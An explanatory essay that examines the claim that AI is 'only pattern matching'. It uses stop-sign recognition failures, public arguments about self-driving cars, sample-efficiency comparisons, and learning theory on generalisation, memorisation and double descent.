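# Is AI only pattern matching? The claim, and the evidence on inputs a system has never seen

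## What the claim says, and what it predicts

"Pattern matching" is a common description of how modern artificial intelligence (AI) systems work, and a common criticism of them. Critics mean that a chatbot, or the vision software in a driverless car, produces its output only because the input resembles earlier examples. They conclude that the system will fail on inputs unlike those examples. The phrase has at least four meanings in these arguments, and the conclusion follows from only some of them. *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2025) notes that even researchers who study pattern matching usually discuss it without a precise definition.

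### How a network learns from examples

Most current AI systems are neural networks, programs that turn an input into an output through many layers of simple arithmetic. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives, $x$, by adjustable weights $W$, adds constants $b$, and, in the most common design, replaces any negative result with zero, giving $\max(0, Wx + b)$. The weights and constants are the network's parameters. A large language model, the kind of network behind a chatbot, has between ten billion and a trillion of them.

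A much smaller network can be trained to report whether a photograph shows a stop sign that drivers must obey. Engineers collect photographs, and people label each one yes or no. The network's parameters start at random values, so its early answers are guesses. After each batch of answers, a training program compares them with the labels and adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. Nobody writes a rule about octagons or the colour red, so whatever the finished network uses to recognise the signs came from these adjustments. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, describe the same procedure for chatbots, which learn to predict the next fragment of text over billions of steps.

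The photographs used to make those adjustments are the training data. Engineers set aside other photographs, the test data, and use them only to measure how well the finished network performs. Dive into Deep Learning's *Generalization*, a textbook chapter, explains why with an example of two students. One memorises the answers to past exams, and the other learns the patterns in them. The first gets a perfect score if the exam repeats old questions but may be helpless if the questions are new, while the second might still get 90% of the new ones right. A car will never encounter its training photographs on the road, so it needs the second student's skill. This skill is called generalisation, which means performing correctly on unseen inputs, those absent from the training data.

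A perfect score on the training data cannot show whether a network has memorised the data or learned something that applies to new data. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026) describes a 2017 experiment in which researchers trained networks on randomly assigned labels. The networks fitted these labels perfectly, which they could do only by memorising them. Networks of the same design generalised well when trained on real labels. The capacity to memorise all the training data is therefore poor evidence that a network has done so.

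Test data usually come from the same collection as the training data, but the inputs a system receives in use may be different. Distribution shift is a systematic difference between the training data and those inputs, as when a recogniser trained on Californian summers is used in a Norwegian winter. The less a system's performance falls under such a shift, the more robust it is. A system that drops from 99% correct to 97% would count as robust, but one that drops to 60% would not.

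### Two senses of "unseen"

Suppose the finished recogniser receives five pictures. The first is a photograph from its training data. The second is a new photograph of an ordinary stop sign on a pole. In the third, snow hides half the sign. In the fourth, a road worker holds the sign. The fifth shows a stop sign on a roadside advertisement, and the right answer there is no, because drivers don't have to obey an advertisement.

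The ordinary new photograph is an unseen example of a familiar kind. The other three pictures may each belong to a new kind, if the training data contained nothing like them. A standard test set mostly measures performance on familiar kinds, which is the easier case, because engineers tend to make the set by splitting one collection at random. Riya, Hoque and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of Real-Life Traffic Sign Alteration on YOLOv7*, trained a widely used object detector on European road pictures and tested it on 88 images. The detector found all nine stop signs in them. That is a good result for ordinary stop signs, but the sample is very small, and the result doesn't show how the detector would handle snow or road workers.

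A kind of input stops being new to a system once the training data include enough examples of it. *Tracking the Elusive Stop Sign* describes a 2020 talk by Andrej Karpathy, then head of AI at the carmaker Tesla, about stop signs that are waved by construction workers, attached to school buses or hidden behind foliage. Karpathy also described how his team trained the company's software on the foliage cases. *How Tesla uses neural network at scale in production*, a set of notes by the blogger phucnsp (2020), describes a stop-sign test set with separate groups for heavy snow or rain, hidden signs and tilted signs.

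Whether an input is new also depends on which features are compared. Moving the camera a metre to the left changes most of the pixel values, so nearly every photograph is new when compared by raw pixels, but the same photograph is close to thousands of old ones in outline and colour. The road worker's sign has a familiar face in unfamiliar surroundings. The face on the advertisement is also familiar, but its purpose has changed.

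Researchers disagree about whether new inputs fall between a network's training examples. Freeborn describes one camp's result that inputs made of a hundred or more numbers almost never do in the plain geometric sense. The AI researcher François Chollet holds that the comparison should use the features a network has learned, and that new inputs often do fall between the training examples when compared that way. Freeborn thinks both are probably right. The same picture can be outside the training data when compared by pixels but inside it when compared by learned features.

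Freeborn also describes a toy case from the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who trained a small network to return whatever number it received, using only even numbers. It worked on nearby even numbers but produced nonsense for odd ones. Seven is between six and eight in size. But in binary, every even number ends in 0 and every odd number in 1, so a network trained on even numbers in binary has never seen an example with a 1 in the last place. Whether seven is "inside" the training data therefore depends on how the numbers are compared.

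### Four readings of "pattern matching"

On the *lookup reading*, the system stores its training cases and returns the answer that belongs to the nearest one. The pure case is a thought experiment of 1981 by the philosopher Ned Block, now known as Blockhead: a machine whose makers have programmed in a good reply to every possible question, so that it only ever retrieves. Freeborn gives a way to separate such a machine from a learner. Let $L(D)$ be the length of a full listing of the data, $L(H)$ the length of a proposed regularity, and $L(D \mid H)$ whatever remains to be listed once the regularity is known. The regularity offers real compression only if

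$$L(H) + L(D \mid H) < L(D).$$

A lookup table never passes, because it grows by one entry with each photograph. Good scores on new test photographs count strongly against this reading. But "nearest" depends on how resemblance is measured, and a table that compared pictures by outline and colour would do rather well on new photographs. Even storage and retrieval fails on unseen photographs only when the measure is a bad one.

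On the *surface-cue reading*, the system has compressed its data, but it has done so using superficial features that happened to accompany the right answer in training. Researchers call these features shortcuts, and Freeborn gives an image's texture and background as examples. An experimenter can test for a shortcut by separating the cue from the right answer and checking which one the output follows. When Riya and colleagues put the letters "KFC" on a red octagon, their detector reported a stop sign with more than 80% confidence. It also reported a stop sign when shown a green octagon with the word STOP. The detector relied heavily on shape and apparently very little on the lettering. However, it had only four categories to tell apart (traffic lights, stop signs, pedestrian crossings and speed limits), and probably nothing in its training data required it to use the letters.

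On the *interpolation reading*, the features are useful, but the system is reliable only within the range of its training data. Chollet writes in his textbook that deep-learning models make sense of new inputs by interpolating, and so can handle only inputs very close to those they met in training. Chang and colleagues made a version of this idea precise enough to test. Their networks received three symbols. A hidden rule combined the first two into an intermediate result, and another combined that result with the third. Two pairs of symbols count as interchangeable if they have led to the same output in at least $k$ shared contexts and never to different outputs. The "coverage" of a training set is every input that one can reach from a training example by swapping interchangeable pairs.

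Inside the coverage, the networks gave right answers to combinations absent from their training data, and learned to do so faster when more contexts had supported the swap. Outside it, accuracy stayed at chance, about one in fifty, however long training continued. The experimenters deliberately used random tables as the hidden rules so that no other regularity could help, which meant no learner could have worked out the missing entries. Real tasks do have other regularities, and Chang and colleagues list some that would let a learner go beyond the coverage. For example, a learner that has grasped that order does not matter in a sum can apply this to pairs it has never seen. Their work establishes that pattern matching, under a strict definition, succeeds on many unseen inputs.

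That leaves the *broad reading*, on which a pattern matcher is anything that uses regularities learned from data, however shallow or deep. This is true of almost any learner, including the good student in the textbook and Johannes Kepler, who found that an ellipse with the Sun at one focus would produce the planetary positions Tycho Brahe had recorded. Since a red octagon and a law of planetary motion both qualify as regularities, no experiment could count against the broad reading, and it predicts nothing about snow.

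The first three readings can be tested, and all three can be true of the same system. Freeborn cites attacks that extract word-for-word passages of training text from language models. This proves that the models store some of that text, though such passages are very rare in their output. A recogniser might likewise store a few unusual photographs, rely on a shortcut for some signs and use reliable features for the others.

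### Predictions for the five pictures

The table uses a red octagon as the surface cue. The broad reading has no column because it is compatible with every outcome in every row.

| Picture | Lookup | Surface cue | Interpolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the training data | Right | Right | Right |
| New photograph, ordinary sign | Right only if a stored photograph is nearly identical | Right | Right |
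| Snow over half the sign | A matter of luck | Wrong once the snow hides the outline | Unreliable unless training included signs about as snowy |
| Sign in a road worker's hand | A matter of luck | Right | Unreliable unless training included hand-held signs |
| Sign on an advertisement | A matter of luck | Wrong (a false alarm) | Unreliable unless training included such advertisements, labelled "no" |

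Riya and colleagues found that their detector's confidence fell as simulated snow covered more of the sign, which we would expect from either of the last two columns. But a fairly small patch over the top of the octagon was enough to make it fail, while the same amount at the bottom was not. Reliance on the upper outline explains that difference, since the amount of snow was the same. Detectors have had trouble with partly hidden signs since then. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) reports a road trial in which a person stood in front of a stop sign, and every model missed the sign at 25 miles per hour.

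The road worker's sign should distinguish between the two columns, and *Smart Automotive Technology Adherence to the Law* (2021) describes a similar case. A BMW driver-assistance system identified fixed stop signs but missed one held by a school crossing guard. A system that relied only on a red octagon should have caught that sign. The miss fits the interpolation reading, but it would also fit a different surface cue, such as the pole. The surface-cue reading has this weakness in general, because it yields no prediction until someone names the cue.

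Systems err on the advertisement by applying the learned pattern too broadly, whereas in the snow they applied it too narrowly. Jalopnik's *This Billboard That Confuses Tesla Autopilot Is A Good Reminder* describes a Tesla that kept braking for a stop sign pictured on a billboard, a mistake it says almost no human would make. Avoiding one kind of error can make the other more likely. In OECD's *Waymo Robotaxis Tricked by Stop Sign T-Shirt in Arizona* (2024), driverless taxis stopped for a man with a stop sign on his shirt. According to Carscoops, he suspected that the cars took him for a construction worker holding a sign. Cars must stop for such workers, which makes stopping for the shirt partly understandable.

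### The missing premise

Matching patterns does not by itself imply that a system will fail on inputs it has not seen. Critics who draw that conclusion also need the premise that the patterns are shallow (tied to surface cues) or local (good only near the training examples). The lookup reading, with a crude measure of resemblance, includes this premise, but no network that does well on new test photographs matches patterns in that sense. On the broad reading, the system does match patterns, but this does not imply that the patterns are shallow or local. A critic can easily defend the claim in its broad sense and then draw the conclusion that follows from the lookup sense.

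Millière and Buckner use the name Redescription Fallacy for a closely related mistake, which is concluding that a system cannot have some ability because its workings can be described in less impressive terms. Their example is a piano, which produces harmony even though it can be described as hammers striking strings. To show that a piano cannot produce harmony, one would also need evidence that hammers striking strings cannot produce it.

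"Fails" also needs care, because an error by the recogniser does not necessarily cause an error by the car. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) points out that stop signs blow over in the wind or are missing where they should be, so designers have to build cars that stay safe when sign detection goes wrong.

Critics also infer from a failure that a system lacks a skill. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, compare this to a tutor whose pupil does well on the tutor's own arithmetic tests but no better than chance on everyone else's. The tutor is right to suspect memorised answers, but a single failure is weaker evidence because something other than a missing skill may explain it. Language models have miscounted the letter "r" in "strawberry", usually because the model receives the word in chunks such as "str", "aw"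 and "berry" and has no direct access to the letters. Similarly, a recogniser may miss a snowy sign because it learned too crude a pattern, or because the camera overexposed the snow and left no visible outline. To tell which, an experimenter has to vary the snow and the exposure separately.

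## How the description is used in public arguments

Gill Pratt, the head of Toyota's research institute, gave one of the more careful public versions of the claim in about 2020. When Ross asked him in *The Masterminds Behind Toyota’s Self-Driving Cars* when the limits of deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks) become apparent, Pratt answered that deep learning is "really high-performance pattern matching". Engineers pair an image with the result it should lead to, and repeat this up to millions of times. Pratt granted that people match patterns too, as when they stop at a stop sign, but he said it is a fallacy to conclude from such cases that pattern matching can do everything intelligence does.

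In Pratt's example, a driver at a street corner who sees a mother holding a child's hand is pretty sure that the two won't cross against a red light. If the driver sees two teenagers with blue hair, skateboards and a disaffected look, jaywalking seems much more likely. Pratt said that drivers don't need 100,000 earlier cases to know this, because they understand what it is to be a teenager or a mother. He conceded that engineers could train a network on this kind of data and that it would match the pattern, but said they would "have to know to do it."

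That concession changes the claim. If a network can learn to tell the family from the skateboarders, the obstacle is that somebody has to foresee which distinctions will matter and collect data on them, rather than pattern matching itself. This is a form of the interpolation reading, and it is still too strong. A network that predicts pedestrians' movements can learn from recorded drives, in which the right answer is whatever the person did next. If teenagers with skateboards jaywalk more often, the recordings contain that fact even if no engineer has thought about skateboards. Pratt's colleague Wolfram Burgard said in the same interview that engineers had tried hand-written rules for such groups and found them hard to tune and sometimes contradictory. He thought deep learning's strength was finding combinations of features. Pratt's worry still applies to situations too rare to appear in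 the recordings, but he gave no evidence on how often drivers guess right about the teenagers.

### Driverless cars are far off

Pratt used the claim to explain why driverless cars were late, but his own doubts about the timetable began with a calculation of how far Toyota's cars travel. On the night after he signed his Toyota contract in 2015, he multiplied some rough figures and got ten billion miles a year. The true figure must be much larger, because at his 10,000 miles per car, that total covers only a million cars, far fewer than Toyota has on the road. Over such distances, even very rare mistakes lead to regular crashes, whatever causes the mistakes. Toyota also had a commercial reason for modesty, since it was building a system called Guardian to back up the driver as well as one to replace the driver.

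In March 2020, Stefan Seltz-Axmacher, co-founder of the driverless-truck company Starsky Robotics, wrote a farewell post explaining why the company was closing. He said the industry's biggest problem was that supervised machine learning (training on labelled examples) is "a sophisticated pattern-matching tool" rather than real artificial intelligence (quoted in Crowe, 2020, *Starsky Robotics co-founder on self-driving truck shutdown*). His supporting argument was mostly that each improvement to a model costs far more than the one before, because engineers find it harder to collect new examples of the rare events the model still gets wrong and need more accurate data to improve it further.

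This argument works without the phrase, because it applies to any learner that improves by seeing rare events, however deep the regularities it learns. Seltz-Axmacher was also explaining why his business failed. A $20 million funding round had collapsed in November 2019, and he blamed a trucking recession and investors' dislike of Starsky's business model as well as the technology. His trucks relied on remote human drivers once they left the highway, so the view that software could not do the whole job favoured his own design.

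Other writers used the phrase more broadly. Mind Matters' *Star self-driving truck firm shuts; AI not safe enough soon enough* (2020) took the closure as a sign that rapid progress had flattened out, leaving a long tail of "edge cases", which are situations that developers regard as rare or extreme. Each kind of event in the long tail is rare, but there are so many kinds that such events are common overall. Curmudgucation's *AI Is Not Going To Drive Trucks (Or Your Classroom)* (2020), a blog post about education, applied the phrase to schools. It argued that AI is just pattern recognition and has no hope of assessing essays, because the better ones contain something unexpected. One truck company's trouble with rare road events is very weak evidence about whether AI can assess essays.

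Gary Marcus was already making this argument in 2016. In an interview that year, which he reprinted in his August 2023 essay *Face it, self-driving cars still haven’t earned their stripes*, he said that driverless cars were terrific in clear weather in Palo Alto but had difficulty with anything they had not seen, because "the systems are just memorizing things". People, he said, can reason instead, so someone with little experience of parades who sees a crowd in the road can decide to stop and wait.

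In the 2023 essay, Marcus adds two new failures and treats them as the same problem. In the first, a robotaxi got stuck in concrete, which is a fair example of an edge case. In the second, ten other robotaxis stalled in a busy street after losing contact with their operations centre. This is poor evidence for the problem because it was a communications failure, and even a car with excellent reasoning would have stalled if its makers had programmed it to stop without a connection.

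### AI is brittle and therefore dangerous

Missy Cummings, an automation expert and former senior safety adviser to the US road-safety regulator, used the same premise in 2023 to argue for regulation. In IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, she wrote that the AI in cars and the AI in chatbots work on the same principles. In her account, a chatbot guesses the next word and a car guesses the next steering input, both statistically and without understanding the situation. She concluded that both struggle when the world does not match their training data, with far worse consequences on the road.

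Her best example is a March 2023 crash in which a driverless car from Cruise hit the back of an articulated bus. The software used the dimensions of an ordinary bus to estimate where this one ended, and rejected correct laser measurements. This is close to what the interpolation reading predicts. Some of her other examples are less clear. She lists phantom braking, in which a car brakes hard for no obvious reason, and reports that the regulator had received 758 complaints about it in two Tesla models by May 2022. But she also calls its cause a mystery, so it cannot support one explanation over another. She blames some crashes on coding errors, which can also occur in software that uses no machine learning.

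Cummings describes a language model as "consulting an archive assembled during training" and a car's software as drawing on a database of labelled images. This is the lookup reading, which is wrong as a general account. Her case for oversight doesn't depend on it, because if a system fails in ways that engineers cannot predict, a regulator has reason to demand tests and operating limits however the system works. She called it irresponsible to demand a ban or even a pause.

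### AI needs a different technique

Ed Olson, chief executive of the driverless-vehicle company May Mobility, used the claim more constructively in February 2026. He told Tech Brew that odd human behaviour is a harder problem than odd objects, such as a disco ball carried down the street, which general-purpose vision software handles fairly well. He said companies that try to collect every edge case are playing "the game of Pokemon", and that there are too many rare situations for this to work. A 16-year-old fresh from driving lessons, by contrast, can reason through unfamiliar situations. He estimated that a system that learns by rote needs hundreds of millions of miles of data, while one that can reason about how people behave needs much less.

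Olson's company competes with Waymo, which has recorded far more driving, so it benefits from the argument that miles matter less. Tech Brew describes a sector that is moving from hand-written rules towards more AI, in the hope that it will reason better. Olson's remedy therefore still relies on learning from data, which is pattern matching on the broad reading.

The same is true of a more ambitious proposal from Yann LeCun, who shared a Turing Award for his work on deep learning. In LeCun and Manyika (2026), in *Learning Abstractions*, he says that developers must train a language model for every situation it may meet, and that it gives nonsense on questions from the long tail. He wants systems with a "world model", which takes the state of the world and an imagined action and predicts the next state:

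$$s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t)$$

A system with a good $f$ could try out actions internally and plan in a situation it had never faced. LeCun wants $f$ to predict an abstract summary of the scene, because nobody can predict every pixel of a video. But $f$ would still be a neural network trained on data, so his disagreement with the makers of language models is about which regularities a network should learn. He is executive chairman of AMI Labs, a company with a stake in his answer.

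### The learner driver

LeCun supports his case by comparing how much training people and AI systems need, a comparison that appears throughout this debate. According to Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022), a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours, while the best driving systems need millions or billions of labelled examples and millions of simulated trials. Gairola (2026), in *Yann LeCun Says LLMs Are 'Incredibly' Useful*, reports that he repeated the point at a summit in India in February 2026. IEEE Spectrum's *AI and Psychology Researchers Debate the Future of Deep Learning* gives a more colourful example, in which a car may need to crash into a tree 50,000 times in simulation before it learns not to. The argument is that networks cannot be learning what people learn if they need so many more examples, and that they will fail wherever examples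 are scarce.

The usual reply is that a teenager learning to drive has already been learning for years. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* compares nearly two decades of seeing, moving and dealing with other people to "pretraining", which gives a network broad knowledge. Driving lessons are then like "fine-tuning", which adapts the network to one task. A network that starts from random parameters has to learn what an object is while it learns to steer. Miller adds in an online comment that governments and engineers have designed roads, rules and licensing around human drivers, so the environment also favours the teenager.

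A 2018 experiment by Dubey and colleagues, described in *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, supports this reply. They asked people to play a simple platform game, then removed the cues players normally rely on. Plain blocks replaced meaningful objects, textures hid which surfaces were usable, and one version turned the game on its side. When they masked the main object cues together, the time people needed rose from under 2 minutes to over 20, and many players fell back on rote memory. A learning program on a smaller, related game was largely unaffected by losing the same kinds of cue, since it had never used them. Much of the players' speed had evidently come from what they already knew about ladders and keys. But this was a game, and it doesn't show how much of a learner driver's speed at learning comes from prior knowledge.

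Steven Byrnes, an AI researcher who commented on the post, thinks this reply leaves something out. He says no existing general learning program would drive like a person after the equivalent of 18 years of videos, books and virtual worlds, followed by 30 hours of driving practice, because companies would have taken this much easier route if it worked. The post's author partly agrees that some ideas are missing, but gives a 60% chance that a much larger version of an existing program could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied real driving, though it would be too big for a car's computer.

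Size is a large part of the author's explanation, because bigger models need less data to reach the same accuracy. The writer Dwarkesh Patel has argued that this cannot close the gap. For language models, researchers have fitted the prediction error $L$ to a formula with $N$ parameters and $D$ fragments of training text:

$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here $E$ is the error that no amount of size or data removes, and $A$, $B$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants. Making the model infinitely large removes only the middle term. Patel calculates that, compared with a model that makes the best use of its computing budget, an infinitely large one would need about a tenth of the data to reach the same error. He estimates that people need thousands to millions of times less data than models do. His arithmetic is correct for the formula, but the formula describes text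 prediction by one family of networks, so applying it to brains or to driving is a guess.

Direct comparisons avoid some of these difficulties. In *Comparing supervised learning dynamics*, Huber, Mast and Wichmann (2024) compared people and networks as they learned to classify images. The networks used the data as efficiently as people did, but they showed a lag in generalisation. This suggests that networks do not always need more data than people, but also that critics are right to worry about how networks perform on new examples.

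A result from June 2026 complicates the comparison further. *Self-play reinforcement learning with minimal human data produces human-compatible autonomous driving policies* (2026) describes a driving program trained with only 30 minutes of human demonstrations, about 2,500 times less than comparable methods use. Training took 15 hours on one consumer graphics card, and the finished program coordinated well with human drivers. It still needed a lot of practice, which it got through self-play, in which the program practises against copies of itself.

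Critics often use the learner-driver argument to draw a conclusion about reliability, but even if the argument is right about learning speed, a slow learner can become a very good driver. Twenty hours of practice may earn a teenager a licence, but the public expects a better record from a robotaxi. Russell Ong, whose employer iMerit sells edge-case data, told Tech Brew that carmakers had learned to aim for about 99.997% rather than 99.9%, which means roughly 33 times fewer failures. Learning speed does matter for very rare events, because a system that needs a thousand examples of something will not learn it from the one example in its records.

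### "Just" a pattern matcher

Some people draw the opposite lesson to Cummings's and treat the description as a reason not to worry. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson attacked this view in an early 2024 talk, which he published as *The Problem of Human Specialness in the Age of AI*. He calls it "Justaism", the view that a chatbot is "justa" next-token predictor (a token is a fragment of text), function approximator or stochastic parrot, and so the idea of AI taking over from humanity is "justa" science-fiction fantasy. He names nobody who holds the whole view. At the time, he was working part-time on AI safety at OpenAI, a company whose products are among those being dismissed.

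Aaronson's main reply separates the empirical question of whether AI will match people at every task or threaten their existence from the philosophical question of whether it will ever truly think. Someone could consistently answer yes to the first and no to the second. When a commenter on his blog wrote that GPT only seems to interpret, learn and judge, Aaronson answered that in that case it would only seem to change civilisation. The joke contains a sound argument, because a machine's effects depend on what it does, whatever we call the process inside. It doesn't show that the fears are justified. A critic could still argue that pattern matchers will be too unreliable to take over anything, but would need evidence about what such systems can do.

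Most of the content in these arguments comes from the word "just". Saying that a chatbot just matches patterns suggests that it has only memorised text, has no internal representation of its subject, and cannot plan. These are separate factual claims, and none of them follows from how the chatbot learned.

Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025), in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, examine two kinds of Justaism. The first is the claim that a system trained only to predict text cannot be doing anything as complex as thinking. They answer that evolution selected people for having children, so by the same reasoning we would be "just next-child producers", yet that objective produced complicated minds. They admit that our ancestors' surroundings may have been richer than online text. They also point out that developers now train most chatbots further, using people's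 ratings and automatic checks of answers, so "only trained to predict the next token" is often false.

The other kind of argument says that a machine cannot think because it is a machine. Hussain and colleagues accept that this is logically valid if thinking is human by definition, but find the definition unhelpful. Researchers once reserved the terms "emotion" and "self-awareness" for people, and learned a good deal by extending them to animals.

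Near the end of their paper, Hussain and colleagues briefly discuss the version closest to "pattern matching", that language models merely reproduce patterns learned in training. They object that people who say this often fail to measure how much a model relies on memory, to explain why memory should rule out thought, or to notice that humans use memory in reasoning tests too. They do not claim that language models think. They also exempt research that identifies particular deficits, which would include the reasoning tests by researchers at Apple.

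In *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, published on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander argues that the critics confuse levels of description. At the outermost level, evolution shaped people for reproduction, and companies shape AI systems for profit. One level in, networks learn by predicting the next token. According to predictive coding, an influential theory in neuroscience, brains learn similarly, by predicting the next sensory input. The next level in consists of the methods this learning has produced. Someone adding three and three is doing arithmetic, not thinking about reproduction or the next sensation. Alexander concludes that people and AI are both predictors at the level of learning, and that both are something more at the level of the methods they learn.

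His argument relies on a theory that may be wrong, and he calls the parallel close but not exact. If he is right that people are also pattern matchers, then pattern matching does not always lead to failure on new inputs, because people often handle them correctly. But this does not show whether a particular system is reliable. A car's software can misjudge where a bus ends even if the bus driver's brain also works by predicting sensations. Comparing the reliability of people and machines requires counting the mistakes of both on the same task.

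### How the predictions turned out

In the same interview, Pratt spoke about end-to-end driving, in which one trained network maps sensor input directly to a planned path or to the controls. He said companies including Nvidia had tried it and "in general, it's been found not to work very well". Most developers divided the work into perception, prediction and planning. His assessment may have been accurate in 2020, but Tesla began giving customers an end-to-end system in 2024. Tesla's customers have now driven ten billion miles with its supervised software, according to *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, though this total includes miles driven on older versions. In February 2026 an analyst at S&P Global Mobility told Tech Brew that end-to-end AI helps vehicles handle situations they have never encountered.

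Wide use is weaker evidence than it may appear, because "supervised" means that a driver has to watch the road and be ready to take over. The analyst described an expected benefit and gave no measurements. Pratt had also not ruled out this outcome, and ended the interview by saying that nothing showed full self-driving to be impossible.

Seltz-Axmacher's forecasts did worse. He reported a consensus that self-driving cars were at least ten years away, and he expected several years with almost no investment. He also thought software would probably match people only at level 3, where the car drives itself in some conditions but a person must take over when asked. In August 2023, a California regulator allowed Cruise and Waymo to operate at all hours across San Francisco. Waymo has since driven about 200 million autonomous miles, according to *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*.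 Investment also continued. Understanding AI reports that the truck company Aurora spent seven years and hundreds of millions of dollars preparing for a single driverless trip between Dallas and Houston.

Sceptics can answer that these vehicles still depend on people. Marcus wrote in 2023 that every "self-driving" vehicle on public roads had either a safety driver on board or somebody watching remotely who could help. Andrej Karpathy, formerly of Tesla, made a similar point about Waymo in a talk that Electrek reported, but he also said that self-driving was "definitely going to succeed" and had simply taken a long time. Whether the ten-year forecast has failed depends on what counts as a self-driving car, since a service that carries passengers around a city with nobody at the wheel arrived early, but no car can yet go anywhere without human help. Pratt was roughly right in guessing that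 driverless cars would first appear in cities, within limits on area and speed.

LeCun has criticized the technique without being pessimistic about the product. In *Most of today's AI approaches will never lead to true intelligence*, he called the driving company Wayve and others like it "a little too optimistic" about feeding large amounts of data to large networks. But he thought it entirely possible that cars without common sense would reach level 5, which means driving anywhere without a human driver.

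Aaronson had bet a colleague $100 that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2026, and he expected sceptics to dismiss the achievement once it came. Two years later, according to Gairola, LeCun told the summit in India that AI excels in mathematics Olympiads but still cannot teach itself to drive in 20 hours.

The warnings about rare events have held up better than the timetables. In 2026 Olson and others in the industry still regarded the long tail as unsolved. Tech Brew also mentions Waymo's difficulties around school buses, but school buses are common, so rarity cannot be the whole explanation. Marcus came closest to a proper test in 2016, when he named particular inputs: snow, rain, a parade, and the driving style of New York. In 2023 he wrote that nearly every word of the old interview still applied, but that snow and rain had become less of a problem. His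 explanation, that the systems were just memorising, gave no basis for predicting which items on the list would improve.

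## What learning theory says about inputs outside the training data

Learning theory is the mathematical study of when success on training examples carries over to new ones. One of its basic results is that training data alone do not determine the correct outputs for unseen inputs. Every learner must also make assumptions, and its performance on a new input depends on whether they hold for that input.

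### No free lunch

Suppose a recogniser has to sort every possible picture of a certain size into "stop sign" and "no stop sign", and has the right answers for a million of them. For any picture outside that million, each complete answer key that fits the training data and marks the picture "stop sign" has exactly one counterpart that marks it "no stop sign" and is otherwise identical. The training data give no reason to prefer either key. Averaged over all possible keys, every learner therefore gets half of the unseen pictures right, whether it looks for octagons or guesses at random. Mathematicians call this a no-free-lunch theorem.

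Learning is still possible under the theorem because the real world is much more orderly than nearly all of those answer keys. In these random keys, two almost identical photographs are as likely to have different answers as the same one. A learner can do better than a coin flip if it has built-in preferences about how to generalize beyond its data and those preferences suit the world. Researchers call these preferences inductive bias.

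Some of a neural network's preferences come from its design rather than its training data. A convolutional network, a common design for images, applies the same small filters at every position in a picture, so what it learns about signs in the top left corner carries over to the bottom right. Other preferences come from the training procedure, which starts from random parameters and changes them in small steps, so it reaches some solutions much more easily than others.

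"It only learned from data" therefore can't settle how a system will handle a new input, because it leaves out the preferences that decide this. The complaint is old. Rothschild (2026) recounts in *The New Associationism* that Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn objected in 1988 that neural networks treat learning as "basically a sort of statistical modeling". They thought that a system sensitive to frequencies would never acquire the systematic rules that human thought needs, and they contrasted it with a learner that frames hypotheses and tests them against evidence. Rothschild answers that testing hypotheses is partly statistical too. He accepts that people can still argue about how systematic today's networks are, but thinks the networks' achievements show that statistical modelling is very powerful. Fodor and Pylyshyn's specific worry, that networks have the wrong preferences for learning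 rules, is a better argument than the bare phrase, but it needs evidence about particular networks and rules.

### Memorising and generalising in the same network

*Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) first reported that networks that generalise well on real labels also memorised random ones. The experimenters used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, and kept the training settings the same when they replaced the real labels with random ones. After training on random labels, the networks were wrong on 90% of new photographs, the error rate expected from guessing among ten categories. The networks could also fit images of pure noise, and they began to do so sooner than with real photographs given random labels.

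These results caused trouble for a standard argument about generalisation. Suppose a training procedure chooses among $M$ possible functions on the basis of $n$ training examples. Then, with at least 95% probability, whichever function it chooses satisfies

$$\text{error on new examples} \le \text{error on training examples} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln M + \ln 20}{2n}}$$

With 50,000 photographs and a million possible functions, the last term is about 0.013, so a recogniser with a perfect score on its training data would be wrong on at most 1.3% of new photographs from the same source. But a network that can fit any labelling of 50,000 photographs in ten categories has at least $10^{50{,}000}$ possible functions. The last term is then at least 1.07, and the formula tells us nothing about the network's error rate on new photographs, because no error rate can exceed 100%.

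*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains why the random labels count against the idea that training only reaches a small, simple part of what the network could represent, which would make the true $M$ modest. If $M$ were modest, the error on training examples would have to be close to the error on new ones. Random labels force a high error on new examples, so the training error should have been high as well, but it was almost zero. Regularisation, a family of techniques for discouraging complicated solutions, can help networks generalise, but it doesn't explain why they do, because they also generalise well without it.

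Researchers still do not agree on why these networks generalise. The formula gives a worst-case guarantee, and the lack of a guarantee does not predict failure. A network with enough parameters to memorise everything may therefore still do well on new inputs.

A network that memorises its training data can still learn something useful. In *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020), experimenters trained networks on CIFAR-10 photographs with random labels, then trained them further on new photographs. The first round of training sometimes helped with the second, because the networks had learned about the photographs themselves. Under other conditions it hindered the second, because the networks' later layers had become too specialised.

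Older theory predicted that as a network gets more parameters, its error on new examples will first fall, because it can capture more of the real pattern, and then rise, because it starts to fit the noise. According to Freeborn, researchers often found a different pattern, which they call double descent. The error falls, rises to a peak at about the size where the network can just fit all its training data, and then falls again as the network grows further.

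Fitting a curve to ten slightly inaccurate measurements gives an idea of how this can happen. If the curve has ten adjustable numbers, usually only one version passes through every point, and it may swing widely between them. With a thousand adjustable numbers, infinitely many versions fit, and a procedure that keeps the numbers small can pick one that swings less. Freeborn suggests that the standard training methods may likewise favour simpler and more stable solutions. A system with more capacity to memorise can therefore perform better on new examples. However, double descent concerns new examples that resemble the training data, so it is little guide to how a recogniser will perform in its first snowstorm.

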